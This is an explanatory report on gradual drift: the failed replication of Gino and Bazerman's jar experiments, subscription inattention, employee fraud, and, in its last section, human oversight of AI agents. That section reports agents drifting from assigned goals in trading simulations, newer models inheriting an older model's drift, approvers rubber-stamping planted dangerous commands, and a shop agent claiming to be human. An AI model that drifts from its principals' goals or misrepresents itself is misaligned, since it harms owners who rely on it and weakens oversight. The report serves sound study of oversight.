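They also found the papers by searching for "normalization of deviance" and similar phrases. Researchers who use the phrase have usually already decided that it fits their case, so the search was unlikely to turn up cases where it didn't. Themes such as pressure to produce and the absence of bad consequences recur across the 33 papers. These themes show how researchers think the process works, but they are much weaker evidence that it causes accidents.

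Some deviations are improvements. Sedlar and colleagues describe clinicians who skip steps they believe are useless or uncomfortable for patients, and staff who wash their hands less often than they should because the wash stations are in awkward places. The rule may need to change in the first case, and the wash stations may need to move in the second. To separate such cases from dangerous drift, a study would have to record deviations as people began to accept them and follow all of them, including the ones that ended well.

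## An experiment on auditors and gradually inflated estimates

An experiment can test whether people who accept a gradual change would reject the same change if it came all at once, which accident reports can't show. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) made this comparison with people who had to approve or reject inflated estimates of the money in a jar. Of the laboratory studies of slow change, it comes closest to an owner approving payments. It reported that people approved more of the inflated estimates when the inflation had grown gradually. But Bazerman no longer stands by that claim, because a repeat of one of the experiments, in which he took part, failed to confirm the result. The original figures are therefore weak evidence of how people behave.

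Gino and Bazerman reported that observers accept misconduct more readily when it grows gradually than when it appears at once, a pattern they called the slippery-slope effect. In their auditing example, an accountant approves a client's honest accounts for three years and finds in the fourth that the client has broken the law in places. In a second version, the client stretches the rules a little further each year and reaches the same point in year four. Gino and Bazerman expected the accountant to be much less likely to refuse to sign in the second version.

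They gave two reasons. People may judge each new action against the ones they accepted before, so their baseline moves. They may also fail to see the change at all, as viewers do when a picture changes slowly. Hartson and Sherman (2012) suggest a third reason, that openly accepting a harmless first step sets a precedent for judging the next one.

### Pennies in a jar

Study 1, the first of the four experiments, had 76 participants, most of them students. They viewed photographs of a jar of pennies on a computer screen and, after some practice rounds that showed the true amounts, spent 16 rounds guessing how much the jar held. In the next 16 rounds they saw someone else's estimate under each photograph and had to approve or reject it. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

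The experimenters supplied these estimates, but participants didn't know whether each one came from an experimenter or another participant. The jar always held about $10. For 38 people, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in round 11. For the other 38, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached about $14 in round 11. Both groups then saw identical estimates up to round 16. Nobody learned whether their decisions were right until the experiment ended.

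In rounds 11 to 16, the gradual group approved 52% of the estimates and the sudden group approved 24%. The gradual group approved more in all six rounds.

The gradual group's approvals rose from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, even though the estimate had fallen by a cent. The sudden group's rose from 3% to 24% over the same rounds. Gino and Bazerman suggest that people may have become less sensitive to inflated estimates after seeing several. That might explain the sudden group's rise, but the gradual group had already been seeing inflated estimates for many rounds. Perhaps the jar looked emptier in some photographs than in others. Approvals in both groups also dipped in round 15 and recovered in round 16, which fits that explanation.

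The comparison leaves out rounds 4 to 10, when only the gradual group saw estimates that were more than 10% too high. Those rounds would matter if the estimates were bills. A person who paid all 16, each for something worth $10, would have overpaid by about $42 in the gradual version and $24 in the sudden one.

It is also debatable whether the participants were judging misconduct, since a guess of $14 for a jar holding $10 could be an honest mistake. Gino and Bazerman checked this by asking 36 other people to rate the estimates, and those who thought an estimate less accurate also tended to rate it less ethical. But the researchers had told the raters that the estimators earned money for being accurate. Someone paid for accuracy has no reason to inflate a guess, so the low ethics ratings may partly reflect a dislike of bad guesses.

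### What an approver stood to gain

Approvers received 4% of each estimate they approved and nothing for one they rejected. There was a 10% chance that the computer would check an approved estimate, and it charged the approver $5 if the estimate was more than 10% off. The average cost of that risk was 50 cents, so for an estimate outside the 10% limit:

average gain from approving = 4% of the estimate − $0.50

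| Estimate for a $10 jar | Approver's 4% | Average penalty | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40 cents | None | 40 cents |
| $12 | 48 cents | 50 cents | −2 cents |
| $12.50 | 50 cents | 50 cents | 0 |
| $14 | 56 cents | 50 cents | 6 cents |

These figures assume that approvers kept their 4% even when the computer caught them.

An approver who only wanted to maximize their average earnings should have approved every $14 estimate, even if they knew the jar held $10. But approving all six of the final estimates earned only about 36 cents on average, with a 47% chance of at least one $5 penalty. We can't tell from the approval rates alone whether people rejected the estimates out of honesty or because they disliked the gamble. Nor can we tell whether those who approved them believed the figure or knew it was wrong and took the money.

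Gino and Bazerman chose the payments to resemble an auditor's position, since auditors have a financial reason to please the clients they check. An owner is in the opposite position, because an owner who pays $280 for $200 worth of purchases loses the extra $80.

### Changing the approver's incentive

The other three experiments tested whether the money explained the result and whether people believed the estimates they approved. In all three, the gradual group again approved more of the inflated estimates.

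| Experiment | People | How approvers earned money | Gradual group approved | Sudden group approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 76 | 4% of approved estimates, with a possible penalty | 52% | 24% |
| Study 2 | 74 | Same as Study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| Study 3, with incentive | 73 | Same as Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| Study 3, without incentive | 75 | A flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct decision | 19% | 3% |

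The figures for Study 2 cover only rounds 11 and 12, because participants then went back to guessing the amount themselves. They earned money for a guess within 10% of the actual amount. The gradual group's guesses averaged $11.14 and the sudden group's averaged $10.23. Seeing the estimates rise slowly seems to have raised the gradual group's own sense of how much was in the jar, but only a little over a quarter of the way from $10 to $14.

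That shift is too small to explain most of the approvals. To sign honestly for $14, a person had to believe that the jar held at least $12.73. If the guesses followed a bell curve with the spread that Gino and Bazerman report, only about 11% of the gradual group believed this, yet the group had just approved 43% of the $14 estimates. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that many people approved figures they didn't believe or hadn't thought about. For an owner, that would be closer to a change of standard or inattention than to a mistaken belief about what the purchases were worth.

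Study 3 compared people who had the original incentive with others who got a flat $10 whatever they decided. Without the incentive, people approved about half as many inflated estimates. But the gap between the gradual and sudden groups remained, so the incentive can't fully explain it.

Study 3 also looked for signs that the gradual group hadn't consciously noticed the inflation. After the approvals, participants completed 12 words from their first letters, such as "CH", which could become "cheat" or "chimp". People in the sudden group wrote an average of 1.34 words related to unethical behaviour, compared with 0.96 in the gradual group. The sudden group also took longer over each decision, at 7.4 seconds compared with 5.6.

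Gino and Bazerman take both results as evidence that part of the effect happens outside people's awareness. But a jump from $10 to $14 would be startling enough to make people think about cheating, even if everyone in the other group had noticed the slower rise. A person who had knowingly decided several rounds earlier to approve everything would also answer quickly. Neither measure involved asking people whether they had seen the estimates go up.

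Study 4 put approvers in a position much more like an owner's. They earned $1 each time they correctly accepted an accurate estimate or rejected an inflated one, so they had nothing to gain by letting inflation through. The gradual group still approved more than the sudden group, but it rejected about four-fifths of the inflated estimates. Even if the original results were sound, they would suggest that most people catch gradual inflation when they are looking for it and profit from finding it.

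The difference in Study 4 also depends on few people. The gradual group had 32 members, and between four and eight of them approved the estimate in each round. The statistical test treated each person's six decisions as if they came from six different people. Someone who approved one $14 estimate would probably approve the next, so the test makes the result look more certain than it is.

### A repeat that did not confirm the result

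Many Co-Authors is a website where researchers who worked with Francesca Gino report who collected the data for their joint papers and who still has it. In his entry for the 2009 paper, Bazerman reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. He has never had access to the raw data and doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the published results.

On 25 February 2025, Bazerman added a statement to the entry. He had taken part in a direct replication of what he calls a representative study from the paper. The replication, which followed the original method as closely as possible, did not confirm the original result. Bazerman wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. He didn't specify which of the four experiments the team repeated, how many people took part or how large a difference the team found, so readers can't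 tell whether the replication ruled out a small effect or only a large one.

This replication is easy to confuse with two others that Bazerman joined, neither of which involved jars of pennies. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested a different paper, about how seemingly irrelevant factors influence judgments of unethical behaviour. Bazerman withdrew his support for that paper on the same day, in almost the same words, and in May 2025 he did the same for a third paper, written with Gino and Lisa Shu.

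The *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* page in FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists one failed replication of the 2009 paper. The page doesn't identify the replication, so it may be the one that Bazerman took part in and shouldn't count as a second one.

The failed replication leaves little reason to rely on the claim that gradual inflation itself makes people more willing to approve a false figure. But it doesn't show that people are good at catching gradual inflation. The slippery-slope effect is a difference between two groups, which would also be zero if both groups approved most of the inflated estimates. An owner might miss a slow rise and approve a sudden one for the same reason, such as not reading the bill.

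The failed replication removes the support for the psychological claim that people who approve figures one after another judge each against the last few. It doesn't affect the arithmetic of moving baselines, which follows from the rule an owner uses, regardless of how people behave in experiments with jars.

The jar task also differs from paying bills in ways that could make drift either easier or harder to notice. The approvers could see the jar each time, so they could judge each estimate without remembering earlier ones, whereas an owner can learn little from a monthly total about what the purchases were worth. The approvers also saw the estimate rise by 40% within a single session. A bill that grows by 2% a month takes about 17 months to rise that far, so an owner has much longer to forget the starting amount.

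### The findings about Gino's other papers

In June 2023 Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson wrote in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, a post on their blog Data Colada, that they had found evidence of fraud in four papers Gino had co-authored. The jar paper is not one of them.

One of them is *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012), which reported that people cheated less when they signed an honesty pledge at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Simonsohn and colleagues found eight rows in the spreadsheet for its first experiment that were duplicated or out of order, all with extreme results in the direction the researchers had predicted. Information stored in the file suggested that someone had moved several rows by hand from one experimental group to another. Simonsohn and colleagues write that Gino was the only author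 involved in collecting and analysing the data for that experiment. They add that, to the best of their knowledge, none of her co-authors, who included Bazerman, helped to collect the data in question.

The journal had already retracted that paper after researchers exposed fabricated data in a different experiment, which Gino had not supervised. Simonsohn and colleagues reported that Harvard, where Gino was a professor, had asked for the other three to be retracted. Harvard's investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct, and its report has since become public.

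Gino has maintained that she never fabricated data, according to Freakonomics Radio's *Why Is There So Much Fraud in Academia?* In *Out of Scope*, she also argues that the investigation came too late. She points out that Harvard Business School's policy covered only misconduct within six years of an allegation, with exceptions such as when a researcher has continued to use the disputed work.

The reasons not to rely on the jar experiment are that a direct replication did not confirm the paper's result and one of its two authors no longer stands by its claims. The failed replication doesn't show why the original came out as it did, and findings about four other papers can't establish what happened in this one. Readers may still reasonably want independent confirmation of any result whose data only Gino handled.

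### People's own cheating

Whether observers tolerate someone else's growing misconduct is a different question from whether people slide into worse misconduct themselves, though researchers use similar names for both. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, for example, uses "moral slippery slope effect" for the tendency of people who have behaved unethically to do it again and go further. When an owner's money is spent, the first question applies to the person who approves the spending and the second to whoever does it. The failed replication of the 2009 paper bears only on the first question.

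Welsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, studied the second question in four experiments, each with several rounds. They found that gradually growing opportunities to cheat led people into worse behaviour. They attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people excuse to themselves what they would normally condemn. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) traces the idea to the psychologist Albert Bandura, who argued that people's transgressions become more serious as they reproach themselves less. Welsh and colleagues also found a weaker effect when they first got people to focus on avoiding mistakes.

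Researchers quoted in Big Think describe an experiment in which people solved problems and could cheat for money. In the first round, 50% cheated for 25 cents a problem, and in the last round 60% cheated for $2.50. Among people who had no chance to cheat until the last round, only about 30% did. The comparison between groups is more informative than the rise from 50% to 60%, because the reward also grew tenfold. But the people with earlier opportunities may have learned that they could get away with cheating, which would make them bolder without changing their morals.

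Bribery experiments suggest the opposite. In four studies reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to commit a severe form of corruption when they could do so straight away than when the opportunity came after they had engaged in minor forms. The payoffs were the same in both versions, and people's moral evaluations of the acts didn't account for the difference.

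The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, since cheating on a problem-solving task is not the same as paying a bribe. Working up to a bribe gradually also means doing wrong several times instead of once, which may put some people off. But Köbis and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that serious misconduct starts small. An owner who expects a dishonest buyer to begin with minor overcharges, and so checks only for slow growth, could miss a sudden large theft.

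## Subscriptions and long-running fraud

A card statement lists every subscription charge, and a firm's accounts list every payment it makes. People still lose money to unwanted subscriptions, and firms to fraud by employees, for months or years before they stop it. Research on both gives some idea of how long the losses last, and it concerns real payments rather than estimates of the pennies in a jar.

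### When a payment card changes

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses records from a payment card network to follow customers of ten large US subscription services from 2017 to 2021. The services included entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. The researchers call them A to J because their agreement with the data provider forbids naming them.

Subscriptions usually renew automatically, so a customer who does nothing keeps paying. When a bank replaces an expired or missing card, the customer normally has to give the service the new details or the subscription ends. A new card doesn't make a service less useful, so if many people leave at that moment, some of them had probably stopped wanting it earlier.

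The researchers studied about 635,000 subscriptions on cards that banks replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after the customer signed up. About 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8% in each of the two months around a replacement.

Some of these people may have moved the subscription to another card, which the researchers couldn't see. But spending on groceries and petrol with the new card soon returned to its old level, so people had not generally stopped using the account. Others may have wanted the service but never got round to updating their details. About a fifth of all the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more started paying again during the study.

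### How much revenue depends on inattention

To estimate what the sellers gain, Einav and colleagues built a model of a subscriber's monthly decision. In it, *v* is what the service is worth to the subscriber that month, minus its price:

*v* this month = *ρ* × *v* last month + a random change

Here *ρ* sets how much of last month's value carries over. An attentive subscriber cancels as soon as *v* falls below zero. In an ordinary month, each subscriber is attentive with probability *λ* and otherwise just pays again. Subscribers are always attentive in the month their card is replaced.

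The number of people who leave when their card is replaced helps the researchers estimate *λ*. If subscribers rarely pay attention, many who no longer want the service keep paying until the new card arrives and then all leave together. Most of them would have left earlier if they often paid attention.

The researchers then simulated ten years of revenue twice, once with the estimated *λ* and once with every subscriber attentive every month. If the first figure is *r* times the second, the share of revenue that depends on inattention is 1 − 1/*r*. For service B, *r* is 3.30, so the share is about 70%.

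| Service | Left in an ordinary month | Left in each replacement month | Average months between decisions (1/*λ*) | Revenue that depends on inattention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3% | 12% | 6 | 70% |
| J | 4% | 7% | 3 | 56% |
| I | 1% | 15% | 22 | 54% |
| A | 2% | 9% | 9 | 52% |
| F | 1% | 9% | 11 | 47% |
| D | 1% | 8% | 11 | 37% |
| C | 3% | 5% | 4 | 34% |
| H | 1% | 5% | 11 | 29% |
| E | 2% | 5% | 8 | 29% |
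| G | 3% | 5% | 2 | 12% |

The average share is about 42%. It depends on both how quickly people lose interest and how often they pay attention. Customers of service J make a decision about every three months, but most soon stop wanting the service, so even a short delay adds a lot to what they pay.

Across the ten services, subscribers who would have cancelled at some point if fully attentive stayed for an average of 34 months instead of 13. Some of the extra 21 months may not have been wasted, because a person who forgets to cancel may later come to value the service again, whereas in the model, anyone who cancels never returns.

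People may also keep paying because cancelling is a nuisance. Einav and colleagues fitted a second model in which everyone pays attention but finds it a hassle to cancel, or to renew when their card changes. This model fits the data about as well as the first for half of the services and a little worse for the rest. In it, the hassle raises sellers' revenue by an average of 120%, compared with 87% from inattention in the first model.

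The card data can't separate the two explanations. The researchers think inattention probably matters more, and cite a survey by the consulting firm West Monroe in which nearly 90% of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. Strulov-Shlain, in *Discussion*, a set of slides about the study, agrees that much of the revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but thinks it's unclear how bad this is unless we know why they don't cancel.

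These subscribers usually paid the same charge each time, even as they came to want the service less. The study therefore measures inattention rather than a failure to notice a gradual rise. Its closest parallel is an agent that spends a steady $200 a month on things its owner no longer needs.

### Fraud by employees

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about people who defraud the organization they work for. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

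Two types of fraud resemble an agent's purchases. Expense schemes, in which employees claim money back for inflated or invented costs, lasted a median of 18 months. Billing schemes, in which employees get the employer to pay false invoices or buy things for their personal use, lasted 14 months.

Expense schemes also took money slowly, at about $1,900 a month compared with $6,400 for billing schemes. Small losses plausibly attract less attention, but frauds at the cash register took even less money, about $1,200 a month, and lasted only 12 months.

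Frauds that lasted longer cost more. The last column below shows each median loss divided by the midpoint of its duration range, in months.

| Time before detection | Median loss | Rough loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | $40,000 | $11,000 |
| 7–12 months | $100,000 | $11,000 |
| 13–18 months | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| 19–24 months | $168,000 | $8,000 |
| 25–36 months | $250,000 | $8,000 |
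| 37–48 months | $429,000 | $10,000 |
| 49–60 months | $800,000 | $15,000 |
| More than 60 months | $1,115,000 | No upper limit to the range |

If thefts usually started small and grew, we might expect longer frauds to cost more per month. The monthly loss is fairly flat across frauds lasting up to four years, so these figures give little sign of such growth. But they compare different frauds instead of following each one over time. Fraudsters who quickly get greedier may also get caught sooner, which would keep them out of the lower rows.

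We can't infer how long a typical fraud lasts from the 12-month median, because the survey leaves out undetected frauds. Each examiner also described only the largest case they had investigated in the period, and only if the investigation was finished and they were reasonably sure who was responsible. Leaving out undetected frauds probably makes the median too short and choosing the largest cases probably makes it too long, but we can't tell which effect is stronger.

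### How the frauds came to light

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. No other method exposed more than 5%. Those other methods included examining documents and reconciling accounts, which are the most similar to comparing an old bill with a new one. More than half of the tips came from employees, and most of the rest came from customers, suppliers or anonymous sources. If only the owner sees an agent's purchases, few other people would be able to tip them off.

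Checking the records rarely exposes a fraud, partly because the records are often false. Fraudsters created fake paper documents in 39% of cases and altered real ones in 33%, and only 11% of cases involved no concealment. An agent's spending can drift without the agent hiding anything, so an owner who looks should find the drift more easily than a fraud. The 12-month figure for fraud is therefore a poor guide to how long an accurate record of drift would go unread.

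Organizations that carried out surprise audits found frauds after a median of 8 months, compared with 16 months for those that didn't. The median was 9 months with active data monitoring and 16 without it, and 8 months with mandatory job rotation or holidays and 12 without them. A temporary replacement may know little about past spending, like the successors in the fisheries section, but their arrival can interrupt the concealment.

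The controls may not have caused the faster detection, because larger organizations are much more likely to have them and also differ from small ones in many other ways. For example, 16% of victim organizations with fewer than 100 employees used surprise audits, compared with 52% of larger ones.

Finding a fraud often came too late to get the money back. ACFE reports that 56% of the organizations recovered nothing.

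### The missing comparison

Neither source shows whether people are more likely to overlook a bill that rises in small steps than one that rises by the same amount all at once. The closest evidence comes from Einav and colleagues. Two of the ten services they studied raised their basic monthly price once during the study, by $1 to $2, with a negligible effect on cancellations. But customers may have noticed the increase and thought the service was still worth having, and no service made a large increase for comparison.

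Marketing researchers have compared how buyers evaluate several small price changes and one large one. Mazumdar and Jun (1993), in *Consumer Evaluations of Multiple versus Single Price Change*, found that people judged several price increases more harshly than a single increase of the same total size. A Florida Atlantic University dissertation, *Consumer evaluations of multiple price changes over time* (2001), extends the comparison to changes spread over a period. Both studies concern price changes that buyers know about, so they don't show whether buyers would notice a series of small increases.

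There appears to be no sound study of whether people notice gradual price increases in their subscriptions. A company could run one by raising the price by $2 each month for a year for some customers, chosen at random, and by $24 at once for others. It would have to ask both groups what they pay now and what they paid at the start, as well as count cancellations, because customers in the first group would have paid less by the end of the year and might stay for that reason. Until then, the claim that gradual increases escape attention in real bills rests on analogy and on the arithmetic of moving baselines.

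### Making the owner decide again

One remedy for inattention is to end a payment unless the customer chooses to renew it, and replacing a card tests this remedy by accident. Einav and colleagues cite similar evidence from Denmark's competition authority, which found that subscribers were 70% more likely to cancel after a rejected payment.

The researchers used their first model to estimate what would happen if every subscriber had to make this choice at regular intervals. With no forced choices, inattention raises revenue by an average of 87%. The figure falls to 67% with a choice every year, 49% with one every six months and 28% with one every three months.

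These estimates hold prices and the original group of subscribers fixed, although both could change. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2023) reports a randomized experiment with a European newspaper in which some offers renewed automatically and others didn't. Fewer people signed up for the offers that renewed automatically, so some people evidently expected that they might forget to cancel. These people already protect themselves to some extent, so a forced choice would help them less.

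The estimates also assume that people give every forced choice their full attention. The card study can't test this, because the researchers included only accounts whose card changed exactly once during the main study period. By the sixth renewal, an owner might click "approve" as automatically as they used to pay the bill. Frequent renewals also take time, and an owner who misses one could lose a service the firm needs.

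Forced renewal is a better remedy for a constant, unwanted charge than for drift, because the owner has to decide whether to continue but can do so without comparing the charge with earlier ones. If a $200 bill grows by 2% a month, it will be about $225 at the first six-monthly renewal, but the renewal notice may not show the earlier figure.

Showing the amount from the previous renewal would help, since the increase over six months is 12.6%, enough to alert an owner who reacts at 10%. But growth of 1% a month would add only 6.2% between renewals, and this owner would approve it every time. If the renewal notice also showed the original $200, the owner would see an increase of more than 10% at the second renewal, when the bill would be about $225.

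## AI agents that spend their owners' money

Nobody seems to have tested whether owners notice when an AI agent's spending drifts slowly. Researchers have instead measured how people supervise agents, mostly ones that write software, and how far agents stray from their instructions, mostly in simulations.

The closest thing to direct evidence is *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies 695 failures in people's dealings with agents. In 56 of them, about 8%, the agent's behaviour drifted over repeated use from its intended role or from what the user currently wanted. Most of the 56 involved agents with little autonomy that carried something over from earlier exchanges and adapted to it in ways nobody had asked for. In some of the others, the agent kept working on its assigned goal while its decisions drifted from it, which was visible only in the accumulated results. The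 8% is a share of the failures collected, not a rate for agents in general, and the collection misses drift that owners never notice because it can include only failures that someone has noticed.

### How much buying people hand over

Surveys disagree about how many people would let an agent buy things for them. IT-Online's *Consumers want AI to help with shopping, not make purchase decisions* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner surveyed 322 US consumers in January 2026 and found that, in every category, at most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* reports that 6% would let an agent buy on its own. But ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* reports that 69% of respondents to a survey for Croud, a marketing agency, were open to AI buying something without their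 approving the individual transaction.

The wording probably explains much of the gap. Someone who would let an agent reorder the same printer paper, but not choose a new brand, could answer yes to Croud's question and no to Gartner's. People may also use agents for other things without being comfortable letting them pay. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports that 68% of US adults used an agent at least weekly, but half were uncomfortable with one using their card details.

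Many people would let an AI agent make payments if they could approve each one. The payments company GoCardless asked 300 UK consumers what they would need before letting AI make payments for them, and 45% put approving every payment in their top three (*64% of people are open to agentic payments*, 2026). Programmers have had this kind of control over agents for some time, but it has not protected them well.

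### Approving every step

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

To see whether people read the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not why. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced a routine one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

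Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fading attention, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who had always clicked fastest. The testers also had less at stake than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to support a change to its product. Since August 2026, the automatic check has replaced most permission requests by default on several of its plans.

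A planted command should be easier to catch than slow drift, because the command is dangerous on its own, while each purchase in a slow drift can look ordinary. An owner could examine every $4 order carefully, approve each one for a sensible reason, and still end up with a set of purchases they would never have chosen. An automatic check has the same problem if it also reviews one action at a time. Anthropic's check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, not for a trend across months of small orders.

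### Less checking or different checking

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

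Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this, but they don't show that people supervise as much as before. A user who has stopped approving steps can't stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic mentions this possibility, and adds that software is unusually easy to test, so the pattern may differ in other kinds of work.

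The reasons people gave for interrupting the agent, or that Anthropic's software inferred from the session, were mostly about the current task. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People can notice such problems by watching the agent work, but they can't detect a year's drift in spending by watching today's purchases, however closely.

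A study of code review also supports the idea that vigilance fades. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell from about 1.0 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.8 in the last tenth. Meanwhile, approval rates for code by human programmers in the same projects fell, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient with everyone.

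Yu and colleagues think the fall in comments favours habituation over a reasonable increase in trust. That inference is shaky, because reviewers also have less to say about code that needs no changes. The agents were updated during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. Approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence that better agents don't explain the whole change. But project teams may also have learned which jobs to give an agent.

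The same person can gradually lose vigilance and also deliberately change how they check. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Sometimes they chose to hand over the checking, and sometimes they didn't notice that they had stopped doing it properly. Some stayed busy but looked only at surface signs, such as whether the agent had finished or the result seemed plausible. An owner who sees that the bill is "about right" is relying on such a sign. Matching effort to the stakes is sensible for a single $4 purchase, but it can leave hundreds of such purchases unchecked.

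### When an alarm stays silent

Automation complacency is the tendency to check less carefully because an automated system is usually right. A blog post, *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues. Participants with an automated aid that usually warned them of problems missed 41% of the anomalies it didn't flag, while participants without the aid missed 3%.

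On those occasions, people who had the aid did much worse than people who had to look for themselves. A budget alert with a moving baseline could have the same effect, because an owner may assume all is well when it doesn't go off during a slow rise in spending. An owner with no alert might read the bill. However, the simulator study tested quick reactions to flight problems, not how often people check their bills.

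Experts take similar shortcuts with agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests, and that an agent would follow its plan. Owners make a similar assumption if they conclude that an agent bought the right things because its spending is within budget.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" to AI in 2025. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that companies become less careful or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger is mainly concerned with security, including attacks that use instructions hidden in material an agent reads. His comparison explains how companies could come to trust agents more than the evidence justifies, but it does not measure how often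 this happens. As with the shuttle, we would also need to know how many companies relaxed their checks because the agents had become more reliable.

### Whether agents drift from their goals

Lax supervision does an owner little harm if the agent keeps doing what the owner wants. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents do so, using AI models as portfolio managers in a simulated stock market. Each agent had one goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news stories and emails that pushed it towards the other goal but never told it to change.

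The researchers first ran each simulation without the pressure, and measured drift as the difference in how the agent invested:

drift = share invested according to the goal without pressure − share invested according to the goal with pressure

If an agent put 80% of its available budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift was 0.2. Any negative result counted as zero.

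When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was lower emissions. Telling them to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case. An owner's instructions can therefore affect how far an agent strays, and they also give the owner something to check the agent against.

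In a harder version, the agents pursued profit temporarily and then had to return to cutting emissions. They drifted more by failing to act than by acting. Some bought the right new stocks but kept high-emission ones they had been told to sell. A purchasing agent that behaved this way would choose new supplies well but let old subscriptions renew.

Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were copying patterns from their own earlier behaviour. If so, an agent's recent purchases would influence what it bought next, giving it something like a moving baseline. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

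#### Newer models and inherited drift

The best of these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly drifted in the harder version, and Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare later models. But in *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with newer models. These showed almost no drift over 30 rounds under the original kind of pressure.

The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model. GPT-4o mini ran the simulation first and drifted, and each newer model then continued from its record. Several kept drifting. In one version, they invested new money correctly but failed to sell unsuitable stocks that the older model had bought. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drifting across the experiments. Most of the models recovered when Menon and colleagues moved the test to a simulated hospital emergency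 room, so the risk depends on the task.

An owner might upgrade to a better model to correct an agent's poor choices, but give the new model the history of those choices as a guide. The new model may then treat them as normal, much as a new bookkeeper might accept a bill that had already grown. Menon and colleagues found that models could identify the correct goal and still fail to pursue it, so an owner can't rely on asking the agent what it is trying to do.

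Neither study tested slow drift over months. The simulations lasted dozens of rounds, gave agents conflicting goals, and often put blunt pressure on them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiments show that some agents can drift, but not how often a current agent would drift when buying from an ordinary shopping list.

Long-running agents also compress the record of their earlier work to save space, which can silently erase information, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents. If an owner's instruction were erased, the agent could stray from it without any pressure to do so.

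Spending can also drift from what the owner wants while the agent follows its instructions. An owner who asked for data on an industry two years ago may no longer work in that industry. The agent keeps buying the data because nobody told it to stop, and it would pass a test of whether it still pursues its original goal.

### An AI shopkeeper

In 2025 Anthropic and a partner company, Andon Labs, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the agent's instructions, which were to make a profit by stocking popular products and to avoid orders much larger than the shop's machine could hold. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was good at finding suppliers of unusual items but lost money over time.

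Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees goaded the AI agent Claudius into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The overseers had identified these problems by June 2025, when Anthropic published a "performance review" of Claudius and concluded that it would not hire the agent for such a business.

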